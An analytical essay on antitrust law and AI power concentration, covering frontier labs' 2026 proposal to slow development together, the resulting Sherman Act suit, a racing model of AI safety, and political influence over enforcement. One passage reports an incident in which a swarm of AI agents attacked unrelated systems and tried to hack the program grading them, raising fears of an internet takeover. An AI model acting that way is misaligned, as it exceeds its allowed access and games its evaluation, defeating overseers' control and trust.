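The structuralists' concern with bottlenecks fits this case best. A duty to keep supplying the government would help only if officials could enforce it against the only company that understood the system. Officials would be safer with a second supplier, or with a copy of the software and staff who could run it. The purchasing department can require both when it signs the contract, without relying on antitrust law.

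AI makes this form of dependence harder to escape. When employees hold the knowledge, a government can hire them away or, in an emergency, order them to keep working, as it could probably have done with the engineers behind SpaceX's Dragon capsule. If the knowledge is in an AI system that takes instructions only from its owner, there may be nobody to hire. The dependence can also be on access to a capability rather than on a service. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* (2026) discusses Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic let selected partners strengthen their defenses before it released a model with much better hacking abilities. By that account, Anthropic behaved responsibly, but a private company was deciding which infrastructure to protect first.

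### Which test flags which case

The table separates three structuralist rules because they give different results. "Flags" means the rule would draw an authority's attention to the case, even if a court later found no violation. The last column refers only to political danger, so a case that is a false alarm there may still be a good antitrust case.

| Case | Consumer welfare | HHI | Cap on total size | Search for bottlenecks | Political danger |
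|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent of every market | Misses it | Misses it | Rightly flags it | Misses it | High |
| 20 firms, one model | Flags it only if prices rise | Misses it when counted by firm | Misses it | Rightly flags the developer | High if the copies share an aim |
| Concrete plant | False alarm | False alarm | Rightly ignores it | False alarm | None |
| Payment system | Misses it | Flags it only in a narrow market | Misses it | Rightly flags it | High |

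Size, concentration and indispensability are separate properties. The operator is enormous, but none of its markets is concentrated and all of its customers could leave. The concrete plant is tiny and the government could do without it, but its market is fully concentrated. The payment company is also tiny and has a negligible share of a broadly defined market, but the government cannot do without it. These cases were constructed to separate the properties. In real companies the properties often occur together, as they do at Nvidia, so a rule based on one will catch some firms that are dangerous because of another. The constructed cases matter more if AI makes it common for firms to have one property without the others, for example by letting one operator manage hundreds of unrelated businesses well.

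Structuralist rules do somewhat better on these cases than the consumer welfare standard, but mostly because there are several rules to apply. The HHI, which structuralists have relied on most in court, identifies the dangerous cases about as poorly as price does. An authority could catch all three by combining a size cap with a search for bottlenecks. But it would also catch many supermarkets, railroads and local concrete plants, and would need another way to decide which of them mattered.

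### What the power is for

Each dangerous case has a harmless version with the same figures. The operator with 2 percent of every market might be a national pension fund that votes its shares as an elected board directs. The 20 copies might only run power stations. The owners of the payment company might never ask for a favor. Neither school's test would distinguish these from the dangerous versions, because no one can tell from prices, market shares and revenues what the people or systems in charge want.

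Antitrust does consider intent in some cases. To prove attempted monopolization, a plaintiff must show that the firm specifically intended to monopolize, often using internal messages. That concerns intent to exclude competitors, but a firm could plan to put itself beyond the reach of the courts without intending to exclude anyone from the market. Anthropic gives Claude different criteria for judging whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate. Claude is to consider whether the actor uses methods widely recognized as fair, such as building better products, whether elections, courts or a free press still constrain the actor, and whether the actor is open about what it is doing. The consumer welfare standard deals mainly with the fairness of the method. A Brandeisian would also care about the constraints, though the HHI does not measure them. The operator could use fair methods and act openly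 but still not be accountable to voters, courts or the press.

However, judging firms only by their aims would be a mistake, even if an authority could observe those aims. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes "systemic" risks, which arise from the way AI fits into society, from the risks posed by people who misuse AI and by AI systems with the wrong goals. It classes concentration of power as systemic because power can become concentrated without any system behaving badly. Aims also change more easily than market positions. A founder may die and leave the company to heirs who want something else, or the company may be sold. In the electricity case, a software update alone could give all 20 companies a new aim overnight without changing their owners, prices or market shares.

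## Agreements among AI developers to slow down

An antitrust authority that judged an AI company dangerous would normally want it to face more competition. In 2026 the heads of several leading developers said that competition was part of the danger, because it pushed them to improve their models faster than they could make them safe. They wanted to slow down together. Antitrust law is strictest when rivals agree to hold back a product, so enforcing it against such an agreement could keep power dispersed but make AI more dangerous.

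### From an essay to a lawsuit

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI systems had begun doing much of the work of building their successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Second, in what he called the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

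Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators employee-level access, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing so. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He wanted to slow progress rather than halt it. He acknowledged that some of the coordination among companies would be "legally challenging". According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations."

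Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably the same day. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On September 15, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that request regulation and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In his view, the regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the existing ones cooperate. He stressed that this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

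On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Their complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* alleges that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages for a nationwide class of subscribers. They don't accuse the companies of faking their safety concerns or object to them asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. In early October the case was still at the complaint stage, with no class certified, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026).

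President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". On September 29 he hosted technology executives at the White House, where six companies signed a voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies had also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The administration dismissed this as "moat-digging", according to a Law360 headline (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

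Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, outlines a law instead of a waiver. The law would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, limit how quickly AI could improve AI, and govern the overall pace of development. He still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In early December, the developers had no exemption, and no statute required them to slow down.

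### Agreement, restraint and excuse

Section 1 applies only to agreements. Anthropic can decide on its own to wait 14 days without violating Section 1, even if it hopes others will follow. If four companies promise one another to wait, they have an agreement whether or not they sign anything.

The complaint in *Buist* tries to prove an agreement from public statements and press reports alone. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes its claim that the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs also argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait for one shows intent. The request is poor evidence of guilt, since a careful company that was unsure of the law would also ask for permission. A bigger weakness is that nobody announced a rate of progress,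 a starting date or a penalty for going too fast, so a judge could decide that four executives had endorsed a goal without promising one another anything. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs most, but several weeks of joint work on safety could have happened without any promise about speed.

If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, the court has to decide how closely to examine it. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, takes up this question in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). When competitors agree to limit output, courts ordinarily condemn the agreement without hearing any justification. A promise to stop developing and releasing models looks much like such an agreement. The companies could reply that they would sell as many answers as before and only improve them more slowly. That might win them a full hearing under the rule of reason, but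 the court could still find the agreement illegal. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, though the agreement left them free to sell as many cars as they liked. The carmakers settled and accepted a ban on such agreements.

The antitrust risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that uses outside tests to determine when developers should pause. If a model shows a dangerous capability, its developer stops work on it, other developers stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the problem is under control. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the scheme raises little legal concern but may also achieve little. If the companies sign a contract with one another, they risk having it automatically condemned. Separate contracts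 with a common auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. Felstead points out that to prove the agreement and its terms, a plaintiff would use the same commitments, notices, verification and penalties that make a pause work.

Under the rule of reason, a plaintiff first shows harm to competition, the defendants then offer a benefit to competition as justification, and the plaintiff can answer that a milder restraint would have achieved the same benefit. The most natural justification for AI developers who agree to slow down is safety. The Supreme Court rejected a similar justification in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics kept clients from comparing prices by forbidding members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price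 competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, and that a judge could not reopen that question for one industry. It added that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute.

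The decision leaves room for some safety rules. The Court accepted that a profession's ethical rules might promote competition, as a ban on deceptive bids would. AI developers could probably defend a common safety test that helped customers compare models. They would have more trouble defending a limit on how fast anyone may improve, because its only justification is that unrestrained competition goes too fast. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient with AI, since its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. A company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation, triple damages, and suits from state attorneys general, who need not follow federal policy.

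A White House accord would not remove that risk for companies that used its meetings to agree on a pace of development. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had jointly propped up gasoline prices, and held that federal employees who knew about the program and tacitly approved it could not give the companies immunity.

### Slower improvement as lost quality

The subscribers in *Buist* complain that they will get less for the same money, which is a standard kind of harm under the consumer welfare standard. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and a subscriber values it at $30. Competition would raise that value by $2 every month, but an agreement limits the increase to $1. The subscriber loses $1 of consumer surplus in the first month, $2 in the second and $12 in the twelfth, or $78 over the year. With 50 million subscribers, the loss is $3.9 billion, and triple damages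 would be $11.7 billion.

A defense could begin with the same subscriber's interest in staying alive. If we value a life at $10 million, which is in the range American agencies use, the slowdown is worth its cost to the subscriber once it lowers their chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by about 1 in 130,000. Anyone who takes the risks in Amodei's essay seriously would expect a larger reduction. A slowdown could therefore pass the consumer welfare standard, taken simply as a definition of harm.

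The companies would still have to prove that the slowdown reduced the risk, and by how much, which would depend on how they used the extra time. Amodei argues that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, and that another year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. This is plausible, but it is a forecast about research no one has done yet. A court would also want to know why the companies agreed to limit speed instead of agreeing only on testing, and whether the limit would end when the danger did. The plaintiffs could point to Anthropic's 14-day wait as a milder alternative. The companies would answer that a wait by one developer doesn't stop the others from going ahead.

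That answer is probably right. A subscriber who switches to a slower, more careful developer still faces the danger from all the others, so she has little reason to pay for caution. Even if every subscriber wanted a slowdown, their purchases would not reveal it. This is a good argument for an agreement, but it is also an argument that competition produces too much danger, which the Court refused to hear in the engineers' case in 1978. The main obstacle, more than the definition of consumer welfare, is therefore the Court's view that Congress should decide when competition is too dangerous.

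The Court would be more willing to hear the defense that cooperation creates something no company can offer alone, as the music pools did with their blanket license. For example, customers might not trust a bank's AI agent to move their money unless every developer's agents had passed the same test. In that case, the test would increase sales. But it would cover the safety of products that people use, while a slowdown is mainly meant to prevent accidents inside a laboratory or accidents that spread to people who bought nothing.

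### Who should have permission to cooperate?

Neo-Brandeisians consider the subscriber's $78 a minor issue. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse", though they propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides leadership. A Brandeisian could object to an exemption even if the companies were sincere, because it would let a few private firms decide together how quickly a technology changes everyone else's life. That decision looks more like legislation than commerce. Regular private meetings about safety would also make it easier for the companies to agree on a position toward Congress.

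In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. He agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous and that regulation should change the incentives, but he objects to an industry policing itself and observes that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow. A leader does benefit if every company keeps its current place. But any company that knew enough to raise the alarm would face the same suspicion, so the suspicion is a reason to check the companies' claims more than to dismiss them. Blocking the agreement also wouldn't put the public in charge, because each company would still set its own pace under pressure from the others.

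For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts whether competitors who slow down for safety need special protection. The Chamber chose the panel, and many of its member businesses would like clearer permission to cooperate, so the answers are not a survey of the profession. Even so, most respondents opposed an exemption, though they would welcome guidance from the agencies. One wanted the government to regulate AI in advance, arguing that major developers had already proved that they lacked the incentive to protect the public. Another warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for setting anticompetitive standards. A third thought that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents even the agencies from weighing safety against competition, and feared that other political goals would follow if they tried. At least one would accept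 an exemption, because explicit coordination without one could gradually weaken the ordinary rules.

The argument for allowing more cooperation is that caution is a collective action problem. Every developer may prefer that all of them be careful, but each believes it will lose if it is careful alone. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead lists joint activities that could help, including testing one another's models, reporting accidents, sharing safety methods, pooling computing power for safety research, and pausing when tests reveal a danger. Of these, only a pause directly limits what developers sell. A rule that permitted the others and left pauses to Congress would avoid most of the conflict with *Professional Engineers*.

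Some evidence suggests that legal doubt discourages even the easier forms of cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only those already on the market. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a suggestion that antitrust concerns may have kept them from testing unreleased models. Companies have other reasons to hide unreleased products from a rival, though. By September 2026, OpenAI was also willing to work with its competitors without an antitrust exemption.

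Cooperation on safety can also exclude competitors. Madhavi Singh argues that Project Glasswing, which included more than 40 companies, could violate Section 1 because members such as Google and CrowdStrike could use Anthropic's model to secure their products before smaller rivals could. She recommends a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a plan. The department issued such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic to companies that wanted to cooperate on medical supplies. A letter could limit what the companies discuss and for how long, but it would not stop private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* from suing.

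In 2024, the Justice Department and FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on new ones. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the department's antitrust division, called a replacement "key to promoting certainty" (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026). The agencies could use new guidelines to explain when they would examine a pause under the rule of reason, but they could not overrule the Supreme Court.

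### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a mathematical version of the claim that competition makes developers careless. In its model, n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad to a team as a disaster.

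The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A little more safety benefits a team only if it wins, so the benefit per unit is 1/n. It also lowers the team's chance of winning by 1/μ per unit, and each lost win costs the team es, the difference between its own success and a rival's. Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives

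s = μ / (ne)

up to the maximum of 1. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

| Teams | μ = 1, e = 1 | μ = 1, e = 0.5 | μ = 3, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 70% |

More teams make a disaster more likely, unless everyone still chooses full safety. For a given number of teams, a high μ makes a disaster less likely or leaves the chance at zero, because skill then decides the race and teams gain less by cutting corners. The danger increases when teams know each other's capabilities. If two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 learn this, the leader will be only as safe as its lead allows. The average gap between them is one third, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 percent. Evaluators who told rivals how capable each company's models were might therefore speed up the race, even if their reports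 on safety slowed it.

The model is too simple for these percentages to serve as forecasts. It assumes a single winner, whereas real developers have repeatedly overtaken one another, and those overtaken have kept selling. It also assumes that only the winner's carelessness matters, although a developer in third place can cause an accident too. Most importantly for antitrust, the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and no government punishes a careless team. The model can help explain why developers might want to bind themselves by agreement, but not whether they would keep the agreement or what else they would use it for.

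### More developers or fewer

If the model is roughly right, a merger between two AI developers could make everyone safer. But it would also give each remaining company more power and leave the government with fewer alternatives like those the Pentagon had when it dropped Anthropic.

People who favor having many AI developers can argue that competition sometimes rewards caution. Amodei believes in a "race to the top". When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is an anecdote from an interested party, but talented researchers are scarce and some of them care about safety. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, goes further. He called having "at least five frontier AI labs" a blessing because they keep overtaking one another, according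 to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). This overtaking is good for customers, but it is also what worries Amodei.

Fewer developers would be easier to supervise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security* warns that remedies such as breakups could disrupt the oversight of AI laboratories. Fewer developers would also mean fewer places where an accident could begin. If each developer independently had a 2 percent chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident would be about 4 percent with two developers and 10 percent with five.

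Keeping the number of capable developers low might be impossible without force, however. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that training the world's best model is enormously expensive, while training one just as good six months later is cheap. If so, a merger between frontier developers would reduce the number only briefly, since followers would soon restore it. Similarly, if a private agreement to slow down delayed its members by more than six months, companies outside the agreement could catch up.

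Reducing enmity between teams may offer a way to avoid choosing between a race and a monopoly. The formula contains the number of teams, n, and their enmity, e, only as a product, so halving the enmity does as much for safety as halving the number of teams. OpenAI's charter, which Felstead quotes, promises that if a safety-conscious project with good values comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A company that kept this promise would have little enmity toward such a rival, because it would treat the rival's success almost as its own.

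Antitrust economists regard a similar attitude as a danger. Their modified concentration index rises with v, the value that a company places on a dollar of its rival's profit. For five equal companies, the index is 2,000 + 8,000v, so it rises from 2,000 to 6,000 as v goes from 0 to 0.5. Enmity and v are not exact opposites, because a company can welcome a rival's safe AI and still want to take the rival's customers. But shared ownership would tend to make AI safer in the racing model and more expensive in the economists' model. It would also give the companies a common interest in politics. Cooperation limited to safety might reduce enmity without raising v as much, which is a reason to permit joint testing and accident reports while forbidding the same companies to discuss prices, customers or lobbying.

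A law could set the pace for every developer without a merger or an agreement. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, since companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. It would also answer part of the Brandeisian objection, because elected officials would make the decision. Ferguson's worry about barriers to entry would remain, but it applies to some rules more than others. A $50 million audit is a minor expense for a developer with $20 billion in revenue, but a developer with $100 million may have to give up. A waiting period that applied only to the most advanced models would instead help the leader's competitors, who could catch up while it waited.

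This helps competition at home but makes the law harder to sustain against foreign competition. A 90-day wait could halve a leader's six-month advantage over any developer outside the law's reach, and some of the strongest followers are Chinese. Legislators could shorten the wait, which would make it less effective for safety, or seek an agreement with China that both governments could verify.

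## Whether competition law should weigh political effects

In the 1978 engineers' case, the Supreme Court left it to Congress to decide when competition is too dangerous. Erik Hovenkamp would also keep corporate political power out of antitrust cases. Hovenkamp agrees that a few rich people and businesses have too much influence, and he calls safeguarding democracy "far more important than protecting competition". He thinks it is a job for other laws, however, and his argument has four premises:

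1. Laws on political activity deal with political harm directly, while antitrust can only make firms smaller.
2. A goal of protecting democracy gives judges nothing to measure, so it could justify any decision.
3. Small firms can pool their influence in trade associations, so breaking up large ones would achieve little.
4. The Constitution protects petitioning and political spending, and courts might strike down an antitrust rule aimed at either.

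If all four are true, a court that weighed political effects would raise prices without reducing anyone's influence.

Much of the structuralist reply predates this version of the argument. In *The Political Content of Antitrust* (1979), Robert Pitofsky, a law professor who later chaired the FTC, accepted that economic goals should come first and asked only that political goals get some weight. He feared that concentrated economic power could breed antidemocratic pressures, that a few private people could end up controlling everyone's welfare, and that the government could feel forced to take charge of an economy dominated by a few giants. He did not want antitrust to protect small shops from efficient rivals or to redistribute income. He also read the law as sparing a monopolist that had won its market purely through efficiency, so his version would not apply to the AI-run firm.

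### Can other laws do the job?

Hovenkamp compares structuralists to a city that deals with speeding near a school by banning every car that can go faster than 25 miles an hour, when enforcing a speed limit there would be cheaper. He argues that legislators should likewise regulate lobbying and donations and leave productive companies intact.

This is a fair description of ordinary lobbying. But legislators sometimes restrict what a machine can do when they don't trust rules about its use. The European Union requires speed limiters on heavy trucks, although speeding in a truck was already illegal. The case for such a limit is stronger when the harm would be severe and hard to reverse.

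A more practical difficulty is that the Supreme Court has blocked many of the laws that would limit corporate political influence directly. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) it struck down limits on campaign spending, and in *Citizens United* (2010) it struck down a ban on independent political spending by corporations. Congress can still require disclosure and limit contributions to candidates. It also forbids federal contractors to contribute to federal campaigns, but a contractor's owner may give their own money, and an independent committee may spend without limit. Hovenkamp acknowledges the problem but replies that the same Court would block antitrust rules with the same aim. If he is right, neither kind of law can limit corporate political influence, a task he considers more important than protecting competition.

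Pitofsky imagines a wealthy family that buys the leading newspaper in each of the twenty largest American cities. The papers serve different markets, so readers wouldn't necessarily pay more. Congress could pass a special law, but if the bill got stuck in committee, he would want the Sherman Act to be flexible enough to deal with the threat. The example applies even better to an AI company with political leverage, because that leverage might be why the bill was stuck. But many bills die because most legislators oppose them, and a judge who steps in whenever Congress fails to act takes over its role.

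Campaign finance law also covers only money, so it would not help a government that depends on one company's payment system. Procurement rules could help, and Hovenkamp's division of labor can easily include them. Including them would improve his argument because they don't limit anyone's speech or break up any company. But officials would have to apply them before signing the contract, when the danger is hardest to see.

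### A measure for judges

Hovenkamp calls the goal of protecting democracy a "blank check". He asks, "How many breakups are necessary to safeguard our democracy?" and says the answer can be whatever one wants. A judge who had to decide whether a particular merger threatened democracy would have little guidance.

Pitofsky would mostly keep political concerns out of trials and let them influence the general rules that officials and courts set in advance. For example, someone who cared only about prices might allow any merger that left the four largest firms with less than 60 percent of a market. Someone who also feared a long trend toward concentration would stop mergers at a much lower share. Once the threshold is set, the judge only has to apply it. Pitofsky considered letting political concerns decide individual cases when a merger of two giants would neither harm competition nor save money.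 Even that troubled him, because the companies could not predict the outcome and might owe triple damages.

He also thought that his opponents exaggerated the precision of economics. When the sixth- and eighth-largest firms in a market of ten merge, they may challenge the leaders or make it easier for everyone to keep prices high. He knew of no reliable way to predict which would happen, and wrote that enforcement already relied on "hunch, faith, and intuition". Economists have better data and methods now, but the two sides in a merger trial still present competing forecasts.

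Fixed rules address only part of Hovenkamp's objection. A judge can apply a 30 percent threshold without discussing democracy, but the goal of protecting democracy does not explain why the threshold should be 30 percent instead of 20 or 10. Legislators choose speed limits and voting ages in much the same way. Vaheesan thinks antitrust will have political content in any case, so he asks who should decide it. Congress has a better claim to choose the threshold than an agency or a court, because voters can replace legislators who choose badly.

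A political goal can also be specific enough to show that a decision was wrong. Pitofsky doubted the Supreme Court's ruling against the Los Angeles grocery merger, which the Court had justified partly by a trend toward concentration. Single-store grocers were disappearing, but the number of chains had risen from 96 to 150, and the two largest chains' share of sales had fallen from 21 to 14 percent. The merged company would have had only 7.5 percent. Fear of concentrated power was therefore little reason to block the merger, though a wish to protect small grocers for their own sake might have been.

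### Pooled lobbying and pooled refusals

Pitofsky answered the claim that small firms can combine their influence by comparing political alliances to cartels. A cartel with many members is hard to organize because they have different costs and plans, and he expected political alliances to have the same trouble. He admitted that there was almost no evidence either way. The later merger studies support him to a degree, since car dealers' lobbying rose after mergers even though most dealers already belonged to an association. When members want different laws, as AI developers did in the 2026 elections, an association may not be able to act at all.

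Hovenkamp's point is also much stronger for lobbying than for threats to cut off supply. In 1983 about 100 lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees, which it did within weeks. The lawyers were free to lobby together for higher fees, but the Supreme Court ruled in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) that their boycott was illegal price-fixing, even though they wanted a change in the law and their customer was the government.

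A single firm that employed all those lawyers could probably have refused the work lawfully. If a court split a government's only AI supplier into five competing companies, the five could still lobby together, but they would risk breaking antitrust law if they agreed to cut the government off until it paid more. A breakup could therefore weaken the threat of a cutoff much more than it reduced lobbying. But if all five ran copies of one model, and the copies stopped work simultaneously without any agreement, a court might find no violation.

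### What the Constitution allows

The Supreme Court has said that restricting some people's speech to strengthen the voices of others is "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". Hovenkamp concludes that an antitrust rule meant to limit corporate influence could fail for the same reason as a campaign spending limit. He adds that the historical debate about what Congress wanted may not matter, because courts cannot carry out a purpose that the Constitution forbids.

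How vulnerable a rule is to a First Amendment challenge probably depends on what it regulates. A law that stops one company from buying another does not limit what either may say. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld a rule against owning both a newspaper and a broadcast station in the same community, although the rule was mainly meant to give the public a variety of viewpoints. In January 2025 it upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or stop operating it in the United States. Both cases had special features, since broadcast frequencies are scarce and the TikTok decision relied on China's access to Americans' data. They still show that an ownership rule can survive a First Amendment challenge even when it affects speech.

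A general limit on mergers would probably survive a legal challenge even if some of its supporters talked about democracy. A rule that counted a company's lobbying against it would be much more vulnerable, because it would penalize petitioning the government.

### Who controls the enforcers?

Lambert and Cooper (2023), in *Neo-Brandeisianism's Democracy Paradox*, argue that a movement meant to disperse power would concentrate it in officials. They say that if antitrust abandoned the consumer welfare standard and the FTC wrote rules in advance instead of leaving courts to judge conduct case by case, three unelected commissioners could regulate almost any business practice they thought unfair. They see this as a threat to the rule of law and the separation of powers. An official with that much freedom could also reward allies and punish critics.

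Structuralists can answer that companies can bend enforcement under the consumer welfare standard too. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) contains unusually detailed evidence about one case. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The two companies were second and third in the American market for wireless networks sold to large organizations, and together with Cisco, the leader, they had more than 70 percent of it. The department predicted higher prices and less innovation, which are ordinary consumer welfare harms.

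That same month, HPE hired three advisers with ties to the new administration. One had recommended candidates for senior jobs in the Justice Department. Another, Mike Davis, had responded to the lawsuit by posting "3 into 2? You must sue." HPE offered to license some of Juniper's software and to invest more than $70 billion in the United States. The antitrust staff rejected the offer and demanded that the merged company sell Juniper's wireless business. Roger Alford, a senior antitrust official at the time, later testified that the division's head, Gail Slater, had told him that Davis threatened to destroy her job unless she approved a settlement. Alford did not hear the threat himself, and he had been fired by the time he testified.

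HPE then appealed to the department's leaders, who agreed to settle in late June, less than two weeks before the trial. The company would license the software and sell Instant On, a small-business product line with about 0.1 percent of the market. HPE drafted the statement explaining the settlement's effect on competition, which the department normally writes. The department removed a pledge on prices but changed little else. Within about a month, the department had fired Alford and another official who had opposed the deal, accusing them of insubordination. Alford said the department treated some parties as "enemies" and settled cases according to political connections.

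The Tunney Act of 1974 requires a judge to decide whether such a settlement is in the public interest. Congress passed it after a similar controversy under President Nixon, when people accused the conglomerate ITT of offering to help pay for a Republican convention in return for a settlement. In the HPE case, a group of states joined the proceedings and obtained internal documents and testimony. Judge Casey Pitts found that HPE had failed to disclose contacts with intelligence and defense officials, and that the government had failed to disclose other remedies it had considered. Even so, he approved the settlement on August 12, 2026.

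The judge wrote that there was little doubt that the merger might lessen competition, but he had no power to block it in this proceeding. If he rejected the settlement, the department could go to trial and lose, since the merged company would have only about 27 percent of the market, or it could drop the case. HPE would then give up nothing. He also held that he could not reject a settlement solely because of how the parties had reached it.

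A senior Justice Department antitrust official defended the settlement by pointing out that no customer had objected to it, and accused thirteen Democratic attorneys general of trying to score partisan points, according to MLex's *'Politically motivated charade' on HPE-Juniper should end now, US DOJ official says* (2026). HPE argued that the merger would help it compete with Cisco and would benefit national security. The government's case had real weaknesses, so an honest official could have chosen to settle. But the risk of losing does not explain the undisclosed meetings, or why the staff who knew the case best had no part in the final negotiations.

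The consumer welfare standard did not prevent any of this. It defines harm, but officials decide whether to sue, settle or drop a case, and lobbyists can influence them under any definition. Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) reports that legal experts doubt whether the act can still prevent such settlements. Congress could require the department to get a judge's permission before dropping a merger case, as it already must before dropping a criminal charge. That would make it harder to abandon a case quietly, though a judge cannot force reluctant lawyers to try a case well.

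Still, the standard did some good. It let the states show how small the remedy was, because anyone could compare a product line that had 0.1 percent of the market to a competitor that had about 10 percent. Judge Pitts also dismissed the $70 billion investment plan as unrelated to wireless networks. A test that weighs political effects can excuse mergers as well as condemn them. Under such a test, HPE could have presented the plan as a public benefit by arguing that the country needed a stronger national champion.

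Paramount's merger with Skydance shows what officials can do with a broader standard. The Federal Communications Commission may approve the transfer of broadcast licenses only if it serves the "public interest". In July 2025 Paramount paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit that President Trump had brought over an interview on its CBS network. Later that month the commission approved the merger, after Skydance promised to appoint someone to review complaints of bias at CBS. Paramount denied any connection between the lawsuit and the merger. But the promise about news coverage was openly part of the approval, and would be hard to justify as protection for buyers. The approval is good evidence for Lambert and Cooper's concern.

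Officials can pursue similar ends by citing harm to competition. In June 2025 the FTC allowed the advertising company Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic on condition that it would not steer clients' advertising away from publishers because of their politics. The FTC said the merger would make it easier for advertising agencies to coordinate boycotts, which is a recognized kind of harm. A month earlier, in an investigation of advertising boycotts, it had demanded documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that had criticized the social network X. In August a federal judge blocked that demand on First Amendment grounds, finding that it was probably retaliation for protected speech. The consumer welfare standard had not stopped the FTC from opening the investigation.

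Lambert and Cooper worried about commissioners whom a president could not easily remove, but that part of their description is now out of date. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* reports that a Supreme Court decision has since weakened the FTC's independence and left it as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is. Voters can now hold the president responsible for both agencies, but this also means a company only has to win over the president.

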